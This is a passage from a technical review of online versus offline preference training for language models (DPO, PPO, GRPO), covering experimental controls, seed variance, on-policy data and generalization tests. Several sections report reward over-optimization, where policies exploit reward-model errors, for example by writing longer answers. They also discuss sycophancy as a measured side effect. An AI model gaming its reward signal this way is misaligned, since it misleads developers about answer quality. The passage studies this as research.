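Lanchantin and colleagues come close to isolating the sampling, since their offline runs already used answers from the starting model. In their mathematics experiments, however, they kept the reference model fixed during offline DPO but updated it during semi-online and online DPO. Updating the reference lets the policy drift further, so these runs differed in more than their sampling. In every chat run, they kept the reference fixed. Tang and colleagues, whose experiment the next section covers, compare the original run directly with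 the resampled one, so the labeler changes along with the sampler.

The runs can also differ in how many distinct pairs they train on. The chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and 1,500 updates with batches of 32, so each prompt was used 48 times. On that schedule, a resampled run would train on 48,000 different pairs. A sampled-once run that stored one pair per prompt would train on the same 1,000 pairs 48 times, and might do worse only because of the repetition. To avoid this, the developer can sample all 48,000 pairs from the starting model in advance.

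If a difference remains, fresh answers matter, for two possible reasons. They may expose mistakes the policy has only recently begun to make, or they may restrain the policy on the answers it now generates, as the coverage account predicts. Adding HyPO's KL estimate to the sampled-once run would help distinguish the two explanations.

**From resampled to PPO.** Resampled DPO and PPO both learn from current answers and the same reward model, so a difference between them isn't evidence about online sampling, or about the loss alone. PPO uses the size of each score, while DPO uses only the order of the two answers. PPO also adds a value function, clipping and an explicit KL penalty. An extra run with GRPO would show how much of the difference depends on the value function. The developer must also decide what to hold equal between the runs, since DPO needs two answers per prompt and PPO can work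 with one.

The four differences together account for the whole gap between the original DPO run and PPO, but each one's share may depend on the order of the steps. For example, relabeling with the reward model might do no harm when the answers come from the dataset but a lot when they come from the policy, where the reward model is less accurate. Testing this requires annotators to judge every new answer. To avoid that cost, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model and treated it as the true annotator. It labeled the original pairs and judged the final policies, while the online runs learned from a smaller model trained on its labels. This setup lets a developer measure how often the smaller model is wrong at each stage of training, but the results apply to a simulated annotator.

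### Equal steps, equal KL and equal reward

Comparing the five models after the same number of updates can be unfair, because an update in one run may move the policy much further than an update in another. Whether one run looks better than another can also depend on when training stops and which benchmark is used. Ivison and colleagues continued one PPO run for three passes over the prompts. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, rose throughout. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was best after half a pass, and its GSM8K score was best after one.

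Developers can save checkpoints throughout each run and compare them in two further ways.

A policy that has moved far from its starting point may forget more, whatever method moved it. Comparing checkpoints at equal KL shows whether one method has more side effects than another that moved the model equally far. Tang and colleagues treat KL divergence from the SFT model as a budget and plot performance against it, estimating it from the policy's answers to 256 prompts. KL values are comparable across runs only if they use the same prompts, reference model and direction of the divergence. Matching KL matters for two comparisons discussed later, that of forgetting under four methods in *RL's Razor* and that of PPO with DPO in *Value Drifts*, where KL is a possible confounder.

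Equal KL doesn't mean equal change in every behavior. Two policies may have the same average KL even though one has become slightly wordier on every prompt and the other has come to express different political views on a few. KL may also differ between the training and test prompts. If offline training tends to move the model further from the reference model, that distance is part of how it causes side effects. Matching on KL removes that part, so the two methods could show no difference at equal KL and still differ in ordinary use.

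Comparing checkpoints at equal reward comes closer to showing developers how much sycophancy or forgetting accompanies a given improvement. The score should come from held-out prompts and, if possible, from a judge that no run trained against. Online training optimizes the reward model's score directly and can exploit its errors, so a PPO model may give worse answers than a DPO model with the same score. Models commonly exploit these errors by writing longer answers. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer during online chat training because their reward model favored length, and they selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted score.

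Sometimes even the weakest PPO checkpoint scores above the strongest offline one. The two methods then can't be compared at equal reward, and extrapolating the curves would only hide this.

### Why equal beta is not equal strength

Using the same $\beta$ in every run doesn't equalize the KL penalty, because $\beta$ doesn't multiply the same quantity in all of them.

In PPO, the strength of a given $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. Some implementations also normalize the scores before training. Of the five PPO implementations that Ivison and colleagues compared, three did this and two, including their own, did not. The same $\beta$ can therefore differ in strength between two PPO runs. Ivison and colleagues also found that the best $\beta$ changed with the reward model, and they lowered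 it from 0.05 to 0.0325 for their larger reward models.

DPO has no external reward scale. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, so how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on $\beta$.

Lanchantin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 or 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, but readers can't tell from these values which policy moved further. Even the direction of $\beta$'s effect can be unclear. Tang and colleagues print an IPO loss with a target gap of $\beta/2$, which grows with $\beta$, yet they describe a larger $\beta$ as stronger regularization. Measuring the KL divergence avoids both problems. Developers should tune $\beta$ separately for each method, choose the setting by held-out reward before looking at any side effects, and then report how far each policy moved.

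### Why released checkpoints don't settle the question

Some developers of open models release a checkpoint after each training stage, for example SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Comparing the last two checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of online training, because the reinforcement learning stage started from the DPO model, so the last checkpoint was trained with both methods. It was usually also trained on new prompts and with a new kind of reward, such as a program that checks mathematics answers.

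An experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues shows how much these other changes can matter. They trained two Llama 3.1 8B models on chat and mathematics in opposite orders, using online DPO for every stage. The model trained on mathematics last solved 54.7 percent of the problems on the MATH500 benchmark, and the one trained on chat last solved 33.3 percent. If the last stages had also used different algorithms, a reader could easily have attributed this 21-point gap to the algorithm.

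Released checkpoints can still show the stage at which a behavior appeared. To attribute the behavior to the algorithm, someone has to train from the checkpoint before that stage twice, once online and once offline.

### How many runs a difference needs

The following numbers are invented. A DPO model gives a sycophantic answer to 20 percent of 1,000 test prompts and a PPO model to 26 percent. Treating the two sets of answers as independent, the 95 percent interval extends this far on either side of the 6-point difference:

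$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{1000} + \frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{1000}} \approx 0.037$$

The interval runs from about 2.3 to 9.7 points, which excludes zero, so these two models probably differ on prompts of this kind. The calculation can't show that the PPO and DPO methods differ, because it includes only one run of each. A different random seed would change the order of the data and the sampled answers, and so produce a different model.

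Suppose instead that the developer trains three models with each method, that the averages are again 20 and 26 percent, and that the standard deviation between runs of the same method is 4 points. The interval now extends

$$2.78 \times 4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}} \approx 9.1 \text{ points}$$

on either side, from about −3 to 15. The data are compatible with a large effect of PPO and with none, so the difference is not established. (The multiplier is 2.78, not 1.96, because six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.) Testing each model on 100,000 prompts would barely help if most of the spread comes from training.

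Changing only the seed has produced a standard deviation of about 4 points, though this was a worst case and the training was SFT. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models five times with different seeds and counted how many unsafe requests they fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the result ranged from 73 to 82 percent, which for five runs corresponds to that standard deviation.

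The spread depends heavily on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances across five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 on another. *SD-Search* (2026) trained three kinds of search agent five times each, and the average score over several benchmarks varied by less than a point. With a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per method would be enough for the invented comparison, because the interval would extend only 2.3 points either side of the estimate. Developers therefore need to measure the spread for the behavior they care about, since a figure from a mathematics benchmark may be far too small for sycophancy.

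With a spread of 4 points, five runs per method would narrow the interval to 5.8 points either side. The developer would need about eight runs per method for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 6-point difference, and nearly 30 for a 3-point difference. Few research groups can pay for that many runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that cost makes comparisons across several seeds rare, and uses three seeds.

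Error bars in published tables often leave out the variation between training runs. Lanchantin and colleagues computed theirs for mathematics from 50 sampled solutions to each problem, so they describe the uncertainty about one trained model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining the same recipe with new seeds produced about twice as much variance as sampling did. The test itself also adds noise. When *Not Just RLHF* (2026) redrew the wrong answers that other models urged the tested model to accept, it gave in between 75.75 and 79.5 percent of the time, with no retraining. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a ranking based on 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

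Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. For each of five seeds, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared a model before and after DPO. The gains on its main score averaged 0.089 with a standard deviation of only 0.010, so five pairs were plenty. Each pair shared an SFT run, so differences between SFT runs largely canceled out. Pairing DPO and PPO runs by seed would cancel less of the variation, because the two methods process different answers from the first update.

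If every repeat in the five-run design uses the same starting checkpoint and reward model, the interval covers only the randomness of the final stage. A reward model that happened to score flattery highly would push every PPO run toward flattery, and the runs would agree closely. To test whether the result holds beyond that one reward model, the developer has to retrain the reward model for each repeat, and ideally the SFT model too.

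## Testing whether fresh samples improve the trained objective

In 2024, several research groups compared online and offline training on the task the model was learning, and online training usually did better. Some concluded that a model has to keep writing its own answers throughout training. But experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that having the model write new answers occasionally works about as well as having it write them at every step, and that a weak model can learn more from other models' answers than from its own.

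### The same loss with and without fresh answers

Tang and colleagues ran the most controlled of the 2024 experiments. They trained a policy with 770 million parameters on four public datasets, using the IPO loss throughout. The datasets covered summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In the online runs, a preference model the same size as the policy labeled the answers.

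The simulated annotator scored each checkpoint by comparing the checkpoint's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was hard to beat because it had trained online against the simulated annotator itself. The prompts came from the training data, so the scores measure how well each method learned its training task, not how well it handled new prompts.

In both online and offline runs, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the SFT model, reached a peak and then fell. The online runs peaked higher on all four datasets and generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The difference was large for summaries and helpful dialogue and smaller for the other two datasets.

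Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the gap. One was that online training covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the unshuffled pairs would have repeated the online run, since the same starting model and data sequence produce the same updates. The policy trained on shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result.

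This experiment is more informative than the main comparison because it changes only the order of the labeled pairs, while the main comparison changed both the sampler and the labeler. Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation, that a reward model generalizes better, is also hard to reconcile with this result, because the preference model had already labeled every pair in the shuffled set. Mild shuffling did no harm, and performance dropped only when the order became much more random. The policy apparently needs answers that are roughly current.

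To test whether the answers in the original datasets were simply too poor, the researchers sampled new pairs from the finished online policies, which wrote much better answers, and had the simulated annotator label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, and the resulting policy performed far worse than the one that had written its training data. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, but widening the difference in quality within a pair didn't reliably help. In a single round of offline training, then, similarity to the SFT model's own answers mattered more than answer quality.

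Policies that ranked answers more accurately did not write better ones, which counts against the explanation that online training wins because its preference model ranks answers more accurately than a policy's implicit reward does. Offline policies ranked 60 to 70 percent of the dataset's pairs correctly. Online policies ranked slightly below 50 percent correctly, no better than chance, but wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate had almost no relationship.

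Tang and colleagues attribute this to the moving target in online training. As soon as the policy learns to tell apart the answers in one batch, it starts generating different ones, so it gets little training on any fixed set of pairs. Offline training has a fixed target, but the policy can reach it without making good answers more likely. The probability of the chosen answers fell in every run. It fell most in the offline runs, where the probability of the rejected answers fell even further.

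The researchers also tested whether the contrastive loss explained the gap by replacing it with plain SFT on the better answer of each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but on the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training was at least as good. With this loss, training on the shuffled pairs worked as well as training online, so the order of the data seems to matter mainly for contrastive losses. One plausible reason is that a contrastive loss works largely by making rejected answers less likely, which achieves little if the policy no longer produces answers like those.

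Increasing the policy to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training, but slowly, and the results don't show whether an even larger policy would close it.

### What PPO added to DPO

Developers in 2024 were mostly choosing between complete methods, so they also wanted to know how much PPO improved on DPO in practice and whether other changes would help more. Ivison and colleagues changed one part of training at a time and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks. Their starting SFT model averaged 56.8.

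| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Choice of preference dataset, with DPO | From 51.5 on the worst of 14 datasets to 61.0 on the best |
| PPO instead of DPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | +0.6 |
| Extra math and coding prompts, with the larger reward model | −0.4 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets. The difference was statistically significant but far smaller than the differences between datasets. On average, PPO led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety gain came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, and without another, Nectar, PPO would have trailed in truthfulness by about 1 point.

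More than half of PPO's coding advantage over DPO came from DPO lowering the SFT model's score. The SFT model scored 45.1 in coding, and the average over the five datasets was 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO. The PPO models were also much more likely to work through a math problem step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of this, which may explain PPO's gain in reasoning.

The larger reward model was clearly better at selecting good answers. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model raised scores by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. After PPO training, this advantage mostly disappeared except in math, where the GSM8K score rose from 53 to 58 percent.

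Xu and colleagues reported larger gaps. In their dialogue experiment with Llama 2 7B, a reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.532 to the SFT model, 0.611 to DPO and 0.718 to PPO. Iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own answers after a reward model has labeled them, scored 0.678, about 60 percent of the way from DPO to PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42 percent of comparisons, preferred DPO's in 30 percent, and rated the rest as ties.

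The differences were most dramatic in competitive programming, where the training signal came from running test cases. These are the results for Code Llama with 34 billion parameters:

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | not reported | not reported | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
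| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

(On APPS, a model solves a problem if one of five programs passes. On CodeContests, it writes 1,000 programs and submits ten of them.)

DPO's zero on CodeContests can't be attributed to the DPO loss alone, because the two methods learned from different information. DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that the model hadn't written, while PPO received a test result for each of the model's own programs. Those results gave PPO new information about correctness that it wouldn't have in ordinary preference training. The DPO model ended up writing meaningless fragments of code.

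The ranking of the methods also depended on tuning. A basic version of PPO, with batches of 64, solved 18.0 percent of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the SFT model. Xu and colleagues raised this to 44.4 percent by normalizing the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. If they had compared iterative DPO only with the basic version, DPO would have looked better at code than PPO.

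### How often the answers need renewing

By 2025, researchers had begun to run DPO itself online, which let them ask a more precise question. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics and on open-ended chat at different values of $s$, the number of updates between refreshes. Two GPT-4 models judged the chat results on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
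|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing the model every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it at every update. Most of the benefit came from renewing the answers at all. This agrees with the result of mild shuffling in the earlier experiment. It also matters for cost, because developers who renew answers only occasionally can generate them in large parallel batches while training continues.

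Chat training needed fresh samples more often. One pass through the chat prompts took only 32 updates, and runs with $s = 100$ were unstable at the settings chosen for chat. The right interval probably depends on how fast the policy changes, so an interval that is safe at one learning rate may be too long at a higher one.

The chat results are the better evidence about sampling because the reference model stayed fixed. Repeated pairs may have hurt the offline run, but repetition seems unlikely to explain the whole 30-point gap on AlpacaEval 2.

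With fresh answers, the choice of loss made little difference. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well in mathematics, and each did better on one of the chat benchmarks in the table. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Neither changed the results much. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answer, a common remedy for likelihood displacement, didn't help either, which they attribute to the chosen answers losing hardly any probability in these runs.

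These findings show that DPO can learn well from a program that checks answers if the policy keeps generating new answers. Its failure on CodeContests in 2024 therefore probably had more to do with the fixed, unfamiliar programs in its training data than with the loss.

### When a model's own answers are poor teaching material

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, argued that the benefit of training on the model's own answers depends on how probable the best answers are under the reference model. They studied small artificial problems as well as full-sized language models. Offline training, even plain SFT, can work well when the best answers already have a high probability, but sampling from the policy generally helps when they are unlikely.

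Suppose annotators like 20-word summaries best, but the starting model usually writes about 60 words. Pairs sampled from the starting model might compare 50 words with 70. Training on these pairs makes the policy briefer, but they contain no 20-word summaries. Once the policy writes about 40 words, new samples might compare 35 with 45, and the policy can continue toward 20 words in small steps. The reward model has to remain accurate throughout, since nobody labels the new summaries by hand.

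Tajwar and colleagues distinguish this effect from that of a "negative gradient", where training actively lowers the probability of bad answers. PPO and DPO both do this, while SFT on good answers does not. SFT spreads probability over all the good answers in its data, so it shifts probability slowly. Methods with a negative gradient can quickly concentrate probability on a few good answers. The effects of fresh samples and a negative gradient add up, which would explain why a contrastive loss on fresh answers performs so well.

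*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, however, describes models that did worse when trained on their own answers. Its experiments used prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers from many models. The policy trained with DPO either on the dataset's answers or on answers it had written at the start of the round. The same preference model labeled both sets. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

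| Starting model | Before | After training on the dataset's answers | After training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| The same Zephyr after a round on the dataset | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama 3 improved three times as much with its own answers as with a fixed dataset, while Phi-2 got slightly worse with its own. Zephyr did better with the fixed dataset at first, but with its own answers after one round of training. The paper attributes these differences to two stages of preference training. At first, the model hasn't learned what people prefer and needs varied examples, which it can't supply because its own answers are too similar and too poor. Once it has learned the basics, it needs high-quality examples, which it can now write itself.

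To separate the effect of answer quality from the effect of who wrote the answers, the researchers also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3, which were better than the dataset's but less varied. The untrained Zephyr gained 5.4 points from Llama 3's answers, compared with 12.7 from the dataset's. After a round of training on the dataset, it gained 8.6 points from Llama 3's answers, 12.5 from its own and 3.0 from more of the dataset's. Quality therefore accounts for a good part of the second-stage advantage, but Zephyr still gained most from its own answers. Without the length adjustment, the difference between training on its own answers and on Llama 3's disappears, with both models winning about 37 percent of the time.

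These results seem to contradict those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found that on-policy data helps most when good answers are far from what the model writes. Two differences between the setups could explain this. UltraFeedback contains good answers from stronger models, so Zephyr could learn directly from answers that would have taken many steps to reach by sampling. And a single batch of the model's own answers doesn't allow for gradual progress, because the policy isn't sampled again after it improves.

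The paper also proposes a test that developers can run before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares two answers from the policy with two from the dataset. If the policy's answers win more than half the comparisons, the paper recommends training on them. They won 62 percent for Llama 3, 40 percent for Zephyr and 23 percent for Phi-2. One caption defines this score the other way around, but only this reading fits the algorithm and the conclusions. The test picked the better data in most cases. It failed for a Zephyr model that had already trained on its own answers. That model's answers won 58 percent of the comparisons, but training on the dataset led to a larger gain.

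A model's stage can vary with the dataset and the judge, because the test depends on both. Pythia 6.9B did better with the dataset's answers here, whereas smaller Pythia models gained from their own answers in Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026) suggests that in mathematics, too, the benefit of fresh samples depends on the model's ability. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, an online variant of GRPO reached 32.5 percent on GSM8K, slightly less than the best offline methods, at 46 times the cost. With 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 58.0 percent, the highest score of any method at that size, compared with 54.4 percent for SFT. The paper attributes this to the larger model producing enough correct solutions to learn from.

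In GRPO, if all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time gets at least one correct answer in a group of eight only about a third of the time, compared with 94 percent for a model that solves it 30 percent of the time. PPO's results on APPS fit the same pattern. On the introductory problems, PPO scored 0.6 points lower than SFT with the smallest Code Llama model, but 2.7 and 5.8 points higher with the two larger ones.

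The same 2026 study trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. Only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO, and it was worse. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO was the most accurate offline method. Small changes to an offline loss seem to help less than better answers do, and the ranking of these variants at one model size may not hold at another.

### Training agents offline

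Sampling is much slower and more expensive when each answer is a long series of actions. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. They found that 50 steps of online training with GRPO cost about $350 in search fees alone, and that each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model entirely offline, with SFT on 33,000 successful searches followed by DPO on 21,000 pairs.

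Offline training can evidently produce a competitive agent. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of hard web searches in Chinese, the offline-trained OffSeeker scored 26.6. WebSailor-32B, a model four times its size that other researchers had trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5. Compared with WebExplorer-8B, an online-trained agent of its own size, OffSeeker scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on three.

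OffSeeker's results don't rule out a benefit from online training. The competing agents had learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Most of OffSeeker's ability came from SFT, and DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. Other agents' published gains from reinforcement learning vary widely. On BrowseComp-ZH, WebSailor-v2's score rose from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B's barely changed, going from 15.7 to 15.1.

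OffSeeker learned from its own attempts, even though its training was offline. Its SFT model wrote the searches in the DPO pairs, and another model scored them. This corresponds to the "sampled once" run of the five-run design, because the agent did not generate new searches during DPO training.

### Over-optimization in both families

Longer training doesn't keep improving a policy, whether the method is online or offline. In over-optimization, the training objective continues to improve while the true quality of the answers declines. In online training, the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Tang and colleagues found that these errors became more common during training, as their preference model agreed with the simulated annotator less and less often.

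Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO is prone to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third offline loss called SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones. For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

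When $\beta$ was small, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. A developer who evaluates a DPO run only at the end may therefore see a much worse model than the run produced earlier. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two losses, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline, as expected from a loss that sets a target for the gap between the log-ratios.

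The decline even follows a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to online RLHF in 2023. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward gained is roughly

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants to be estimated. The gain is largest at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula fitted the offline win rates much better than a quadratic curve in the KL divergence did. But a quadratic curve in $d$ was about as good, so the data support the hump more strongly than this exact shape.

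None of the offline training statistics clearly predicts the decline in win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy on preference pairs had little relationship to the win rate, and for IPO they were related only because larger models did better on both. A drop in the probability of the chosen answers isn't a simple warning sign either. As that probability fell, win rates first improved and only later got worse, so some likelihood displacement occurred while training was still helping.

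Length is the easiest symptom of over-optimization to see. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, a policy can learn to write more without learning what made those answers better. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length predicted DPO's implicit reward best in small models and in runs that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity to change picks up the simplest pattern first. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimization, so the policy must have been exploiting other patterns too.

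Lanchantin and colleagues also found that online chat training lengthened answers. In their mathematics runs, however, solutions could suddenly become very short if the reference model stayed fixed and training was fast. When this happened, accuracy also fell.

The starting model and the judge both affect which method adds more length. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports that Llama 3's answers grew from 1,924 to 2,473 characters after two rounds of training on its own answers, but shrank to 1,723 after two rounds on the dataset. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters at the start, and one round on the dataset more than doubled them to 1,903. A second round, on its own answers, raised the average to 2,575. The Llama 3 model trained for two rounds on its own answers won 50.6 percent of its comparisons before adjusting for length and 44.5 percent after.

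## Testing generalization to new tasks

The experiments so far mostly scored models on the kind of task they had trained on, and Tang and colleagues even reused the training prompts. Developers also need to know what happens when the task changes. Experiments published since *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trace much of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) to the training data. The paper's popular claim that RL generalizes while SFT memorizes may therefore not extend to PPO and DPO, even though PPO is a form of RL and DPO, like SFT, usually learns from fixed answers.

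"Generalization" can mean doing well on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, and there is some theory for this case. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that if the reward model is linear and the data cover the relevant features, the generalization error of RLHF is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound. This section is about a harder kind of generalization, doing well when the instructions, difficulty or subject differ from those in training.

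### A card game and a walk through a city

Chu and colleagues used two tasks whose rules they could change without changing the skill involved. In one, a card game, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The prompt defined jacks, queens and kings as 10 each during training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 is correct under the training rule. Under the test rule, the king counts as 13, so the same formula gives 33, and a correct answer is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

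In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets, past landmarks such as restaurants. The researchers trained it with compass commands ("north", "northeast") and tested it with relative ones ("left", "slightly right"). Both tasks had a text version and an image version. For the image versions, the researchers also tested changes in appearance. They trained on black card suits and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in nine cities around the world.

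The model, Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters, first went through a round of SFT. From that checkpoint, one run continued with SFT on expert answers and another switched to PPO, with roughly equal computation. In the PPO run, a program checked each answer and gave the model the result. If the answer had failed, the model could try again, up to five times in the card game and twice in navigation. A correct formula earned 5 points, and wrong or illegal ones lost between 1 and 3.

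On the rules used in training, SFT generally did well. The exception was the image version of the card game, where it fell well short of PPO. The researchers tried ten more SFT settings there, and none showed a rising trend beyond 30 percent. Outside the training conditions, the two methods moved in opposite directions on every test:

| Changed condition | Starting point | After more SFT | After PPO |
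|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Card color, images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation commands, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation commands, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New cities, images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The figures for navigation commands are the percentage of individual steps that were correct. If errors are independent, a model that gets 91.8 percent of steps right finishes a ten-step route only about 42 percent of the time. In the image version with changed commands, neither method completed more than 1 percent of whole routes. The new-cities test had only 18 routes, so its percentages represent 3, 2 and 14 routes. SFT's decline there is a single route, while PPO's gain is far too large to be explained by the small number of routes.

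Most of the gap between PPO and SFT on the changed rules comes from SFT making the model worse. In text navigation, the two final models are 90.5 points apart because PPO raised the starting model's score by 11 points and SFT lowered it by 79.5. The starting model could already follow relative directions, so part of the drop under SFT comes from losing a skill the model already had, which the next section discusses.

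PPO's reward also can't have trained the model to read the rule, because a king was worth 10 throughout training. A model that read the rule in the prompt earned the same reward as one that always used 10. The PPO model's greater flexibility must have come from how training changed the network, from the feedback between attempts, or from both.

The feedback seems to matter a great deal. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in the text card game, keeping computation equal, PPO improved the score under the new rule by this much:

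| Attempts allowed | Gain under the new rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 points |
| 3 | 2.15 points |
| 5 | 2.99 points |
| 10 | 5.99 points |

All four runs trained on answers from the current policy. Fresh sampling with a single attempt therefore added about half a point, and the chance to revise added the rest. To test whether SFT failed only because its training data contained no revisions, the researchers trained it on flawed attempts together with the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still declined.

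PPO's success also depended on the SFT before it. Without any SFT, the model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't score, and every PPO run failed. After too much SFT on one rule, a checkpoint got less than 1 percent of steps right under the other rule, and PPO couldn't rescue it.

### What a fixed prompt teaches

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure of SFT and then looked for its cause. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. After SFT on correct moves, Qwen solved 98 percent of Sokoban puzzles with the commands from training (up, down, left and right). When the prompt renamed the commands, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, Qwen solved none.

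To find out whether the models had lost the ability to play, the researchers built a fake version of the test in which the prompt defined the commands as numbers but the game accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93 percent of the puzzles and Llama 90 percent. Both models could still play but were ignoring the sentence that defined the commands. This makes sense because that sentence had been the same in every training example and carried no information about the right move.

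To fix this, the researchers drew four random words for each training example and explained in the prompt which direction each word stood for. Separately, they trained the model on worked reasoning as well as final answers. The table gives the success rates for Qwen on Sokoban.

| Training | Original commands | Letters as commands | Random symbols as commands | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
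| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 73% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 97% | 100% | 40% |
| RL (GRPO) | 90% | 76% | 55% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed commands but did not help with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped with harder puzzles but only partly with renamed commands. With both changes, SFT beat RL in every column.

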